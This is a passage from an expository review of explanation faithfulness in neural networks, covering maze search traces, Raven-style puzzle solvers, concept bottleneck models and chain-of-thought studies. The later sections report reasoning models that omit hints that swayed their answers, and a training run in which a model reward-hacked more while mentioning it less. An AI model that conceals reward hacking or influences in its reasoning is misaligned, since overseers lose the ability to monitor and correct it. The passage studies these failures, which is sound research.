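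It is less clear that T5 improved because it learned *reasons*. PaLM's rationales contain facts that a small model may lack, such as the formula for the area of a room, and any text with the same facts might have helped as much. Rationales from GPT-NeoX, a smaller model with 20 billion parameters, helped less, especially on SVAMP (63.0%), which is consistent with both explanations. The published comparisons don't include a control with rationales from other questions, which would have been informative and easy to run. In the closest recent counterpart, a 2026 programming experiment by Light and colleagues, the model generated its own explanations, so knowledge from a larger teacher can't account for the gain.

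### Mazes with the wrong trace

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, ran the control with mismatched explanations. They trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 by 30 grid. The explanations were traces of A*, a classical search algorithm. For each cell it reaches, A* adds the number of steps taken so far to the number of rows and columns separating the cell from the goal. It always continues from the cell with the smallest sum. The trace lists each cell when A* adds it to the queue or finishes with it, along with the two numbers in its sum.

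The model writes this trace before the path, so it can use the steps it has written to work out the path. A program replays the trace to check that every step is a legal move of A*, and separately checks whether the path reaches the goal without crossing a wall.

For the control, the researchers shuffled the traces among the 500,000 training mazes, so each maze kept its correct path but the trace before it described a search through another maze. The table shows the percentage of test mazes solved. Two of the columns are for mazes without loops, which consist of corridors.

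| Training mazes and traces | Corridors | Long corridors | Caves with loops | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors, no traces | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Corridors, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Corridors, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

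After training on corridors, the model with swapped traces kept all of the gain on the same kind of maze. After training on random walls, it did far better than the model with correct traces. A second pair of runs gave a similar gap on random walls (86.8% against 64.9%). None of the traces these models wrote was a valid search of the given maze. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the benefit of the traces does not come from what they mean to a human reader.

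For models trained from scratch, a trace can therefore bring most of the benefit without being about the problem at hand, but it doesn't follow that meaningless traces would work as well. A swapped trace is still a correct search of a real maze. It moves between neighboring cells and its step counts rise by one at a time, so it contains a lot of information about how coordinates on a grid fit together. A model that starts from random parameters has to learn this from its training data, and the paths alone are much shorter than the traces. The benefit could also come from the thousands of extra steps of computation that writing a trace gives the model before it commits to a path. Training on traces of the same length made of meaningless symbols would separate these two explanations. Another useful test would be to train on swapped traces as a separate task, as Hsieh and colleagues did with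 rationales, and then ask for the path directly.

One plausible reason swapped traces do better is that a model trained on correct traces learns to depend on them, and its own traces often go wrong. The model trained on random walls broke the format in 31% of its traces, compared with 4% for its swapped counterpart. In many cases a model kept writing until it ran out of space and never produced a working path. A model trained on swapped traces has learned that the trace is unrelated to the path, so an error in the trace has little effect on its answer. The proof-writing transformers had the same weakness as the model trained on correct traces.

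An experiment with partly swapped traces fits this account. Using a smaller training set of 50,000 corridor mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped a quarter, half or three-quarters of the traces. Accuracy on corridors was 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0% respectively, and it rose again when they swapped all of them. They take this to mean that consistency matters more than correctness. On this reading, a model can learn to follow its trace or to ignore it, and a mixture makes it hard to learn either.

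The same paper contains a result that points the other way. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 corridor mazes with the traces written out in English:

| Fine-tuning | Corridors | Long corridors | Caves with loops | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Paths only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
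| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Valmeekam and colleagues describe this as largely consistent with their main finding, because training on swapped traces still lifts the model far above its starting point. But training on paths alone lifts it just as far, so that is the relevant comparison. Compared with paths alone, swapped traces brought no clear gain anywhere and lowered the score on caves by 23 points, while correct traces raised the score on long corridors by 21 points. The content of the trace therefore mattered in this model. This would make sense if a model mainly learns the basics of grids and coordinates from swapped traces, because a pretrained model largely knows these already. The researchers acknowledge that it may also have seen similar mazes before. They also cite a 2026 companion study by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, which reports results similar to the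 main finding for pretrained models on question answering, so it is still an open question how much trace content matters for pretrained models in general.

The maze result also doesn't extend to explanations in general. Mismatched explanations helped only the maze models trained from scratch, which wrote them out before answering. Caruana's shuffled targets, the programs taken from other questions and the scrambled sentences for the odd-one-out agents were all side outputs, and none helped. This makes sense, because a side output adds no computation when the network answers, and an explanation of a different problem contains little information about the current one.

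Rewarding the maze models for correct paths did not make their traces more meaningful. After a round of reinforcement learning, the model trained on random-wall mazes with correct traces solved 89.1% of mazes of that type, up from 56.2%, but the share of its correct solutions that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Even when a trace was valid, the final answer did not always match it. Before any reinforcement learning, 8% of the outputs from the model trained on corridor mazes with correct traces contained a trace that followed every rule of A* and led to one path, followed by a different path as the answer.

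## Whether the explanation reflects the computation

When a maze model writes a valid trace to one path and then answers with another, the answer clearly did not come from the trace. Most mismatches are harder to detect. If WReN outputs OR and picks the right panel, those two outputs don't show whether it used OR to choose the panel.

### Correct, readable and used

Saying that such a network "knows" the rule could mean that its explanation is correct (the puzzle does follow OR), that a simple function can recover the rule from the shared layers' output, or that the answer head uses that information to choose the panel. The explanation is faithful only if the answer head uses the information.

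Training rewards correct explanations directly, because L_explanation falls as the explanations become correct. It also encourages the shared layers to produce output from which the explanation is easy to decode, because the explanation head is small and has no other input. But neither loss requires the answer head to use the rule, since L_answer is just as low if the head relies on another feature that singles out the same candidate.

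Information can be readable in a network's internal vectors even if the network never trained on explanations. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) studied 1,600 puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, infers how the first grid of each pair becomes the second, and makes the same change to new grids. They recorded the internal vectors of the language model Qwen3.5-27B after it processed three such pairs. In a middle layer, 73.4% of the time (chance is 50%), a puzzle's vector was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation, such as recoloring or moving objects, than to that of a puzzle with a different operation. When they compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure fell to 71.6%.

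The vectors evidently contain some information about the operation, but the model applied the operations unreliably. It got at least one of ten test grids right on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the model relies on this information. To test this, they suggest shifting a puzzle's vector toward a different operation and checking whether the answer changes to match.

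### Two features that always agree

A small example shows how a network can get every answer and explanation right without connecting the two. In a simplified matrix with two candidates, the first fits OR and the second fits AND. The shared layers output two numbers. Feature a is 1 if the grid follows OR and −1 if it follows AND. Feature b is 1 if the first candidate is darker and −1 if the second is. A flaw in the generator makes the right candidate darker in every training puzzle, so a and b are always equal.

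Suppose the explanation head uses only a and the answer head uses only b:

P(rule is OR) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5a))

P(first candidate is right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5b))

Each head gives the right output a probability of 0.993, so each loss is about 0.007. An answer head that used a instead, or any mixture w_a·a + w_b·b with w_a + w_b = 5, would have exactly the same loss. More training puzzles from the same generator would not distinguish these heads, since every such mixture fits them equally well.

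| Condition | Right answers | Right explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Training puzzles | 100% | 100% |
| Feature a set to 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Feature b set to 0 | 50% | 100% |
| New puzzles, either candidate may be darker | 50% | 100% |
| New puzzles, right candidate always lighter | 0% | 100% |

Erasing *a* leaves every answer unchanged, so the network does not use the rule to produce them. When darkness is no longer linked to the right candidate, the answers become wrong but the explanations stay perfect, so a user who judged the network by its explanations would not notice the failure. The explanation head cannot express the shortcut because it can only output OR or AND. WReN has the same limitation because none of its 12 positions represents a regularity among the candidates.

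The original RAVEN had a similar flaw in its candidates.

The explanation loss may still make the answer head more likely to use a. Darkness is easier to detect than a rule, so without explanations the shared layers would probably represent b first, and the answer head would come to rely on it. With explanations, a becomes available to the answer head sooner. Something similar presumably happened to the odd-one-out agents, which came to choose by shape or texture when their explanations named it. But the loss doesn't guarantee that the answer head will use a.

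### WReN's answers and its rule predictions

Barrett and colleagues found that WReN's answers were more accurate when its explanations were correct. It picked the right panel in 87.4% of the test puzzles whose rules it predicted correctly, but in only 34.8% of the others.

Its overall accuracy on the neutral split was 76.9%. If all three figures describe the same puzzles, the share r of correct rule predictions satisfies

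87.4r + 34.8(1 − r) = 76.9

which gives r ≈ 0.80. The puzzles then divide as follows:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right rules | 70% | 10% |
| Wrong rules | 7% | 13% |

On about 10% of puzzles, WReN named the rules correctly and still chose the wrong panel. The 7% of puzzles where it gave the right answer and a wrong explanation are more relevant to faithfulness, since applying the stated rules should usually have led to a different panel. But these cases don't prove that the answers were independent of the rules. An explanation with one wrong position out of 12 may still contain enough to find the answer, and mistaking OR for XOR often doesn't change the missing panel.

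The gap between 87.4% and 34.8% doesn't alone show that the answers depend on the rules, because differences in puzzle difficulty could also produce it. Suppose three-quarters of the puzzles are easy, and WReN gets 94% of their answers and 97% of their rules right. On the hard quarter, it gets 27% of the answers and 30% of the rules right. Suppose also that within each group, WReN is equally likely to answer correctly whether or not it gets the rules right. Accuracy would then be 87.7% when the rules are right and 34.6% when they are wrong, almost exactly what Barrett and colleagues measured.

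These made-up numbers are plausible because difficulty does vary that much. Without the explanation target, WReN scored 78.3% on puzzles with rules about lines and 46.2% on those with rules about shapes.

Barrett and colleagues also broke the result down by part of the explanation:

| Part of the explanation | Accuracy when right | Accuracy when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 86.8% | 32.1% | 54.7 |
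| Attribute | 79.5% | 49.0% | 30.5 |
| Object | 78.2% | 62.2% | 16.0 |

They conclude that predicting the relation is the most critical part of the task. That may be true, but the relation also seems to be the hardest part to predict. The same arithmetic as before implies that WReN got the relation wrong on about 18% of puzzles, compared with 8% or 9% for the object and the attribute. An error in the relation may therefore just be the best marker of a hard puzzle. The result for objects is, if anything, slight evidence against dependence. A solver that searched the lines for a rule that applied to the shapes should rarely find the right panel, yet WReN found it 62.2% of the time when it got the object wrong. This would be less surprising if, in most of those errors, WReN named an extra object alongside the right one.

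Another finding concerns how certain the predictions were. Barrett and colleagues measured certainty as the average distance of the 12 probabilities from 0.5:

certainty = (1/12)·Σ_i |q_i − 0.5|

WReN's answers were more accurate when this certainty was higher. This is useful because anyone can compute the certainty for a new puzzle without knowing its rules. But as evidence of faithfulness, the correlation has the same weakness, since an easy puzzle would raise both certainty and accuracy.

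### Tests that could settle the matter

To tell whether a network uses what its explanation describes to reach its answer, or whether the explanation is only correlated with the answer, researchers need to change something inside the network or in the puzzle, or at least test a prediction more specific than one about overall accuracy.

The most direct method is to erase the information. Suppose both heads are linear, so that for a vector h from the shared layers the rule output is v·h and the answer score is w·h. Replacing h with

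h − (v·h / |v|²)·v

sets the rule output to zero. The answer score changes by −(v·h)(v·w)/|v|², which is zero if v and w are at right angles, as they are in the two-feature network. If the answers survive, the answer head did not need the information in that form. However, the network might hold a second copy in another form, or an earlier layer might already have used the rule. If the answers get worse, the erasure may have destroyed something else as well. Erasing a random direction by the same amount gives a useful comparison.

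Swapping internal states is a more specific test. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this technique, called activation patching, with the sentence "Paris is the capital of". The researcher replaces one of the model's internal vectors with the corresponding vector from "Rome is the capital of" and checks whether the answer changes from France to Italy. One could do the same with two matrix puzzles that have identical candidate answers, one following OR and the other XOR. If copying a vector from the XOR puzzle into the network's processing of the OR puzzle moves its choice to the panel that XOR requires, the vector affects the choice in the expected way.

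However, a copied vector includes everything that differs between the two puzzles. In the two-feature network, copying both features from a puzzle with the other rule would flip the explanation and the answer together, making the answer appear to depend on the explanation. Copying only feature a would flip just the explanation. The test therefore has to isolate the part of the vector that the explanation head uses.

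Researchers can also change the puzzle, which requires no access to the network's internals. In the example matrix with the circles and hexagons, the middle row shows that the shapes follow OR and not XOR. Removing the stars from the right panel of that row turns the rule into XOR, and the missing panel should then have only hexagons. If the explanation switches to XOR but the network still chooses circles and hexagons, its answer doesn't follow its stated rule. If the explanation and the answer both change, they both track the rule, but possibly through separate features. The candidate answers have to stay the same, because a generator with the darkness flaw would otherwise make the new right answer darker, and the network would switch in response to the darkness.

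Finally, wrong explanations can be tested against wrong answers. If WReN labels an OR problem as XOR and uses that rule, it should choose the panel with only hexagons, not just any wrong panel. Differences in difficulty can explain why a network makes mistakes, but not why its mistakes match its own false explanations. The figures from 2018 count errors without recording which panel the network chose. The test also needs an explanation precise enough to imply a particular panel, so the sparse code suits it better than the ambiguous dense one. Even a perfect match could occur without either head using the other's features, because an encoder that failed to detect the stars could lead one head to XOR and the other to the hexagons.

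A mismatch is easier to interpret than a match. In the sorting network that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova examined, the trace's pointers often disagreed with the final answer, which suggests that the answer did not come from the trace.

### Stated rules and output grids

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares explanations with answers on ConceptARC, the set of 480 grid tasks on which Mondorf and colleagues modeled their puzzles. Three language models had to state a rule and produce the output grid. Graders decided whether each rule captured the idea the task's designers intended, fit the examples in some unintended way, or was wrong. The table covers models that received the grids as numbers and could run Python code. The last three columns divide the correct grids.

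| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Humans | 73.0% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

The human figures exclude rules that graders could not classify, which made up about 19% of those given for correct grids. More than a quarter of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, so accuracy alone would overstate how often it had found the intended rule.

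In one task, the right output is the color in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the rarest color codes and return the second smallest of them. The codes are arbitrary labels, but the rule fit the examples and happened to give the right answer. Unlike a head with 12 fixed positions, a model that writes free text can describe a shortcut like this.

Graders also checked whether each rule matched the grid the model produced, even if that grid was wrong. The two matched in 92% to 98% of the cases with numerical input. Beger and colleagues take this as evidence that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning. It is good evidence of what the models did to the grids, but weaker evidence of how they arrived at the result. The models wrote the rule before the grid, so they may have applied it, but they could also have worked out the grid in their hidden reasoning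 and then found a rule to fit it. Asking a model to continue from an altered rule would help to distinguish these possibilities.

A single stated rule may not describe a stable strategy either. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 test cases, its stated rule got the same classification all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases.

When the input was images, the models gave the intended rule more often than the correct grid. o3 gave the rule in 40.0% of its replies and the correct grid in 29.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them in 23.5% and 5.8%. The graders attributed many of the failures to misread images. These models are from 2025 and newer ones may well do better, but finding the right rule would still be different from producing the right answer.

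### Do reasoning models report what influenced them?

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Researchers often test whether the chain of thought is faithful by asking the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint almost certainly had an effect, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

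Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the time. For hints that encouraged agreement with the user, the rate was 53.9%. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

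Such studies can be compared only roughly, because their results depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young found that three ways of classifying the same replies gave overall acknowledgment rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But changing the method would not eliminate a 50-point gap between models.

The final answer can be less informative than the reasoning that precedes it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* analyzed 10,506 such cases in 2026 and found that the reasoning and the final answer diverged in 55.4% of them. The rate was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model whose reasoning acknowledged hints most often in Young's test. Using a simple keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers.

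Whether a model reports an influence on its answer also depends on how that influence is presented. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models with cues that favored one of two options. Every model was less likely to state that it was acting on a preference when the cue was implicit rather than explicit, and when the cue came from a software tool rather than the user. A model that reliably reports one kind of influence may therefore fail to report another.

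Many things besides a planted hint can affect an answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks for unfaithful explanations without choosing a cue in advance, by testing how changes to the input affect the model's behavior. It found cases where the reasoning made no false claim but left out so much of the decision that nobody could have predicted the model's action from it. Giving the evaluators interpretability tools, which analyze a model's internals, did not help them on the reasoning model they tested.

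A model that mentions an influence may still not use its written steps to reach the answer. Researchers can test whether a model needs its reasoning by cutting it short or removing steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) instead tests whether a model follows wrong reasoning, by inserting errors. It finds that the causal role of the reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task, so a single faithfulness figure can't describe a model on all tasks. In an extreme case, the maze models trained on swapped traces could solve a maze after writing out a search of a different one.

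Faithfulness is also weak evidence that an answer is right, because a model can faithfully describe a mistaken calculation. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured how far answers depended on reasoning steps that should not have supported them. Models were consistently less certain of answers that depended more on such steps, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. But the link between unfaithfulness and correctness varied across models and datasets.

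### Training pressure on the written reasoning

Training on the content of explanations, an obvious remedy for omissions, can backfire. A passage from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, shows how. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analyzed an existing small training run for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task properly.

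Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

The run was not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about equally often throughout, so training on the reasoning probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run.

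The two-feature network helps explain why. If its explanation head could output "the darker candidate", penalizing that output would train the head to stop producing it. The answer head would keep using darkness, because that still minimizes its own loss. In a language model, the reasoning can feed into the answer, so penalizing the text might also change behavior. In Google's run, however, the model wrote less about hacking, but the signs of hacking in its solutions did not decrease.

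### Training on facts about the network itself

A different remedy is to change what counts as a correct explanation. WReN's target was the rule the generator had used, which would be the same whatever WReN did internally. Li and colleagues instead trained language models on the results of experiments on a model's own computations. The explanation loss becomes

L_explanation = −log P(E | q)

where q is a question about the model, such as "would the answer change without the hint?", and E is what happened when the researchers tried it. A false account of the model now raises the loss, even if it sounds sensible.

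The questions included what swapping an internal vector would do, as in the example with Paris and Rome, and how removing a hint would change the answer to a multiple-choice question. The table shows the percentage of predictions about Qwen3-8B that were exactly right.

| Model making the predictions | Swapped vector | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no explanation training | 5.0 | 8.9 |
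| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |

Before this training, Qwen3-8B predicted that the hint mattered only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it mattered in about half of cases. Training corrected most of this underestimate.

Llama correctly predicted more than half of the outcomes for Qwen from the outside, presumably from patterns such as which questions have answers that are easy to sway. The trained copy of Qwen did better by 10 and 25 points, which supports the idea that a model has some privileged access to its own workings. In a related task, Llama-3.1-8B was also better at describing what its own internal features represent than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B was at describing those same features.

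These are not quite self-explanations, because the researchers kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to describe it, and training changes the copy. The predictions were wrong in about one case in six for hints and one in three for swapped vectors. Li and colleagues warn that convincing self-descriptions could make people trust a model too much, and that in high-stakes settings people must always check them against more rigorous methods.

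For a puzzle network, a comparable target would be the set of features the answer depends on. Researchers could erase the features one at a time and train the explanation head to predict which erasures change the answer. The correct explanation for the two-feature network would then be darkness, not OR. Training on this target might improve accuracy less than training on the true rules, since learning to output darkness would do little to make the network use the grid. The explanation that most improves the network can therefore differ from the one that best describes it.

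### Useful without being faithful

Explanations may be useful without being fully faithful. Young summarizes an argument by Baker and colleagues (2025) that written reasoning can be highly informative for monitoring as long as it correlates with the behavior people want to catch, even if it doesn't mirror the computation exactly. Several examples support this argument. WReN's certainty could help people decide which answers to check, whatever causes the correlation. The rules on ConceptARC revealed shortcuts that accuracy scores did not. Even the model in the run that Google analyzed mentioned nearly nine in ten of its hacks at the start.

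A correlation between explanations and answers can break without warning. The two-feature network's explanations perfectly predict its answers until the generator changes, and then they are useless. Training can also weaken the link, as it did at Google. Young cites a similar result from Chen and colleagues, in which models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

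A model's failure to mention a hint is especially weak evidence that the hint had no effect. Suppose a hint changes 20% of a model's answers, and the model never reports an influence that wasn't there. If it acknowledges the hint in 39.7% of the answers the hint changed, the lowest rate in Young's test, then finding no acknowledgment lowers the chance that the hint changed the answer only from 20% to 13%. At the highest rate, 89.9%, the chance would fall to 2.5%.

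A model's admission that it took a shortcut is much stronger evidence than its silence, since a model is unlikely to report a shortcut it did not take. Users can interpret silence only if someone has measured how often that model reports that kind of influence, and the measurement may no longer hold after further training. A side output like WReN's has no means of admitting a shortcut, and even if it predicts every rule correctly, that does not show whether the network used those rules to reach its answer. Finding out requires intervening on the network or redesigning it so that it has to compute the answer from the explanation.

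## Networks whose answer must pass through the explanation

If the answer head receives only the explanation as input, the network must use the explanation to answer. A bottleneck enforces this through the way the network is connected. Other designs have a fixed program compute the answer, or train the network until its internal states behave like the variables of a symbolic model. All of these designs place stricter demands on the explanation than producing it as a side output does, and some are less accurate as a result.

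### X-rays and birds

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compared bottlenecks against a side output on two tasks. In the first, a network grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, and the explanation is a set of ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In the second, it picks which of 200 species a photographed bird belongs to, and the explanation is a set of 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as black wings. People have to supply the concepts only for the training examples.

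There are three ways to train such a network. The joint method minimizes L_answer + β·L_explanation, the same sum as for WReN. The sequential method trains the concept part first and then trains the answer part on its predictions. The independent method trains the answer part on the true concepts and connects the two parts afterwards.

| Network | X-rays, typical error in grade | Birds, wrong species (%) |
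|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Concepts as a side output | 0.425 | 16.2 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0 |

On X-rays, the joint bottleneck did slightly better than the side output, though the difference is within the variation between runs. On birds, its error rate was 3.7 percentage points higher. One likely reason is that radiologists use the ten concepts directly when they assign a grade, so little is lost by leaving out the rest of the image. The bird network got about 3% of its attributes wrong, or three or four per bird, and its answer head had no access to the photograph. On X-rays, the sequential bottleneck also needed only a quarter of the training set to match ordinary training on all of it.

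A bottleneck lets people improve a network's answer by correcting the concepts it is computed from. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two of the ten predicted concepts with the true values, the typical error on X-rays fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Correcting concepts that the network produced only as a side output would not change its answer.

Bottleneck networks also made fewer errors when the image backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto one kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The answers-only network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. The published comparison has no side-output network, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from the bottleneck and how much from the concept labels.

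Koh and colleagues gave the concepts in one X-ray network a very low weight (β = 0.01). When they inserted the true concepts, the network's error rose slightly rather than falling, so the numbers in its bottleneck evidently represented something other than the concepts they were labeled with.

### Extra information in the scores

A bottleneck usually passes on a score for each concept, not a plain yes or no, and a score has room for more than the concept. Suppose a matrix puzzle has two candidates in random order, and a flaw in the generator always makes the right one darker. The answer head receives a single number, the probability that the rule is OR. Knowing the rule doesn't help it, because it can't see which candidate comes first, so it should be right half the time. But the earlier layers can learn these scores:

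| Rule | Darker candidate | Score for OR | Rounded explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | first | 0.99 | OR |
| OR | second | 0.90 | OR |
| AND | first | 0.10 | AND |
| AND | second | 0.01 | AND |

The rounded explanation is always correct. The answer head is also always right if it picks the first candidate when the score is 0.99 or 0.10 and the second when it is 0.90 or 0.01, but the rule then plays no part in the answer. Encoding the answer in the scores this way raises the average explanation loss by about 0.05 compared with using only 0.99 and 0.01. At β = 0.01, which Koh and colleagues also used for their joint bird network, that adds 0.0005 to the total loss, while the answer loss drops from 0.69 to nearly zero. Training will therefore favor the code. A person who raises a score from 0.90 to 1 to correct the explanation changes the answer without changing the stated rule.

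Researchers call this leakage. Joint training encourages it, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) also found it without joint training in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to report whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, on a dataset with no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were false for every image. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. It was right 69% of the time, though the true concepts would have allowed only 50%. The score for "4" depends on how closely a digit resembles a 4, which gives the second network information about which digit it is.

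Leakage can even replace a missing concept. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, three independent facts are each true half the time, and the answer is yes if at least two are true. The bottleneck had outputs for only two of these facts, which determine the answer only when they agree. They differ in half of the yes cases and half of the no cases, so a quarter of all yes–no pairs are tied. The AUC, which is the chance of ranking a random yes case above a random no case with ties counted as half, is therefore 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. A network trained on the true values of the two facts scored 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, so its scores for the first two facts also carried information about the third.

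The obvious remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on data whose concepts are unrelated to the answer, and accuracy fell from a high level to about 50%, as it should. Rounding would also break the code in the table above. But it doesn't fully solve the problem, because a hundred one-bit concepts can together hold a lot of information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about digit images than one might expect.

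The other half of the network, from the input to the concepts, may rely on the wrong evidence. It may report black wings because it recognizes the species, or the branch the bird is sitting on. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) used tools that trace a prediction back to the pixels and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. In one example from *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025) masked the parts of a hummingbird that several concepts describe. The scores for some of those concepts went up, and the network still named the species correctly.

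Huang and colleagues add a training term that groups the network's image filters, so that filters in a group respond like each other and unlike the rest. On bird images, their measure of how cleanly the filters divide by concept rose from 0.50 to 0.62, while concept accuracy stayed at about 91%. Concept accuracy is therefore little help in judging how the network arrives at its concepts. These figures come from a single training run, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that cleanly divided groups don't prove that the filters respond to the right part of the picture.

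### Executing the rules of a matrix

For Raven-style puzzles, researchers have replaced the learned answer head with a program. PrAE (Probabilistic Abduction and Execution) works out how likely each rule is, then applies a rule to build the missing panel. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* describes a faster successor, NVSA, which works as follows:

1. An image network turns each panel into probabilities for the number, position, type, size and color of its shapes.
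2. For each attribute, a fixed procedure checks how well every possible rule fits the two complete rows.
3. The system picks a rule for each attribute and applies it to the last row, which gives a prediction for the missing panel.
4. It compares the prediction with all eight candidates and chooses the closest.

NVSA checks rules with vector arithmetic. It represents the number v by combining a random vector e with itself v times, written e^v, so combining e^1 with e^2 gives e^3. If the panels of the top row contain one, two and three shapes, the combined vector of the first two matches the vector of the third, and the addition rule gets a high score for that row. NVSA multiplies the scores of the two complete rows. It can combine whole probability distributions this way, so it doesn't have to go through every case. For 2,000 puzzles with a grid of nine positions in each panel, its reasoning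 took 63 minutes, while an unrestricted version of PrAE's search took more than ten days.

Only the image network learns. Its loss includes the term −log u, where u is the probability that step 2 assigns to the true rule. This term is a rule-label loss like WReN's, but it acts on the probabilities the system uses to choose which rule to apply.

NVSA scored 87.7% on RAVEN and 88.1% on I-RAVEN. PrAE, retrained for the comparison, scored 27.4 and 17.0 points lower, respectively. NVSA was trained only on RAVEN, so its nearly equal scores show that it didn't exploit RAVEN's flawed answer candidates. It couldn't have, because it predicts the missing panel before using the candidates. NVSA scored 68.3% on PGM.

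The system starts with all the rules as fixed code, the list of attributes and their possible values, and the layout of the panels. Its designers also train a separate network for each of the seven layouts. Yet *DIO*, whose network has to learn its rules, reached 99.2% on I-RAVEN when trained on answers alone. The system's weak point seems to be perception. When the researchers gave its reasoning part the true attribute values, it solved 96.9% of the puzzles with nine positions.

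PrAE has also proved hard to train. Its developers reported 77.0% on I-RAVEN, but *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh* reports 19.5% for a rerun with standard settings and no tuning. In the same rerun, PrAE scored between 37.0% and 68.2% on the four splits that test a rule on a held-out attribute. Those splits should be harder, so training on I-RAVEN itself probably went wrong.

PrAE scored 47.9% when the held-out rules were about color, well behind SCL's 65.1%, even though a system with built-in rules should do especially well on held-out attributes, since its code for progression works the same way on color as on size. This is possibly because color never changes along a row in these training puzzles. Without labels for the shades, the image network could assign "7" to the lightest shade and "2" to the next and still solve every training puzzle, because the "constant" rule only requires equal shades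 to get equal numbers. A progression rule requires the numbers to be in order. An explanation can therefore fail even when a program executes it faithfully, because the symbols may not mean what the designer thinks they mean.

### Descriptions as a bottleneck and as a side target

*Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) uses sentences as the bottleneck. The network sees four pictures that fit a description, such as "a blue shape near a yellow triangle", and has to decide whether a fifth picture fits it too. At test time the network isn't given the description, so it writes several candidates, keeps the one that best matches the four pictures, and checks the fifth picture against it.

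In their comparison, the bottleneck network clearly did better than a network that learned to predict descriptions as an additional training target. It also did better on a text task, where a network sees five words changed by a rule and has to change a sixth the same way.

*Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification* (Mu, Liang and Goodman, 2019) identified a problem with that side target. The network had one encoder for the four example pictures and another for the fifth, and only the first learned to predict language. The explanation therefore had no effect on half of the layers that the answer depended on, and the second encoder overfitted. Mu and colleagues used one encoder for all the pictures and ran the comparison again. They also added a task with photographs, in which the network sees one picture of each of five bird species and has to classify new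 ones. The table shows accuracy in percent.

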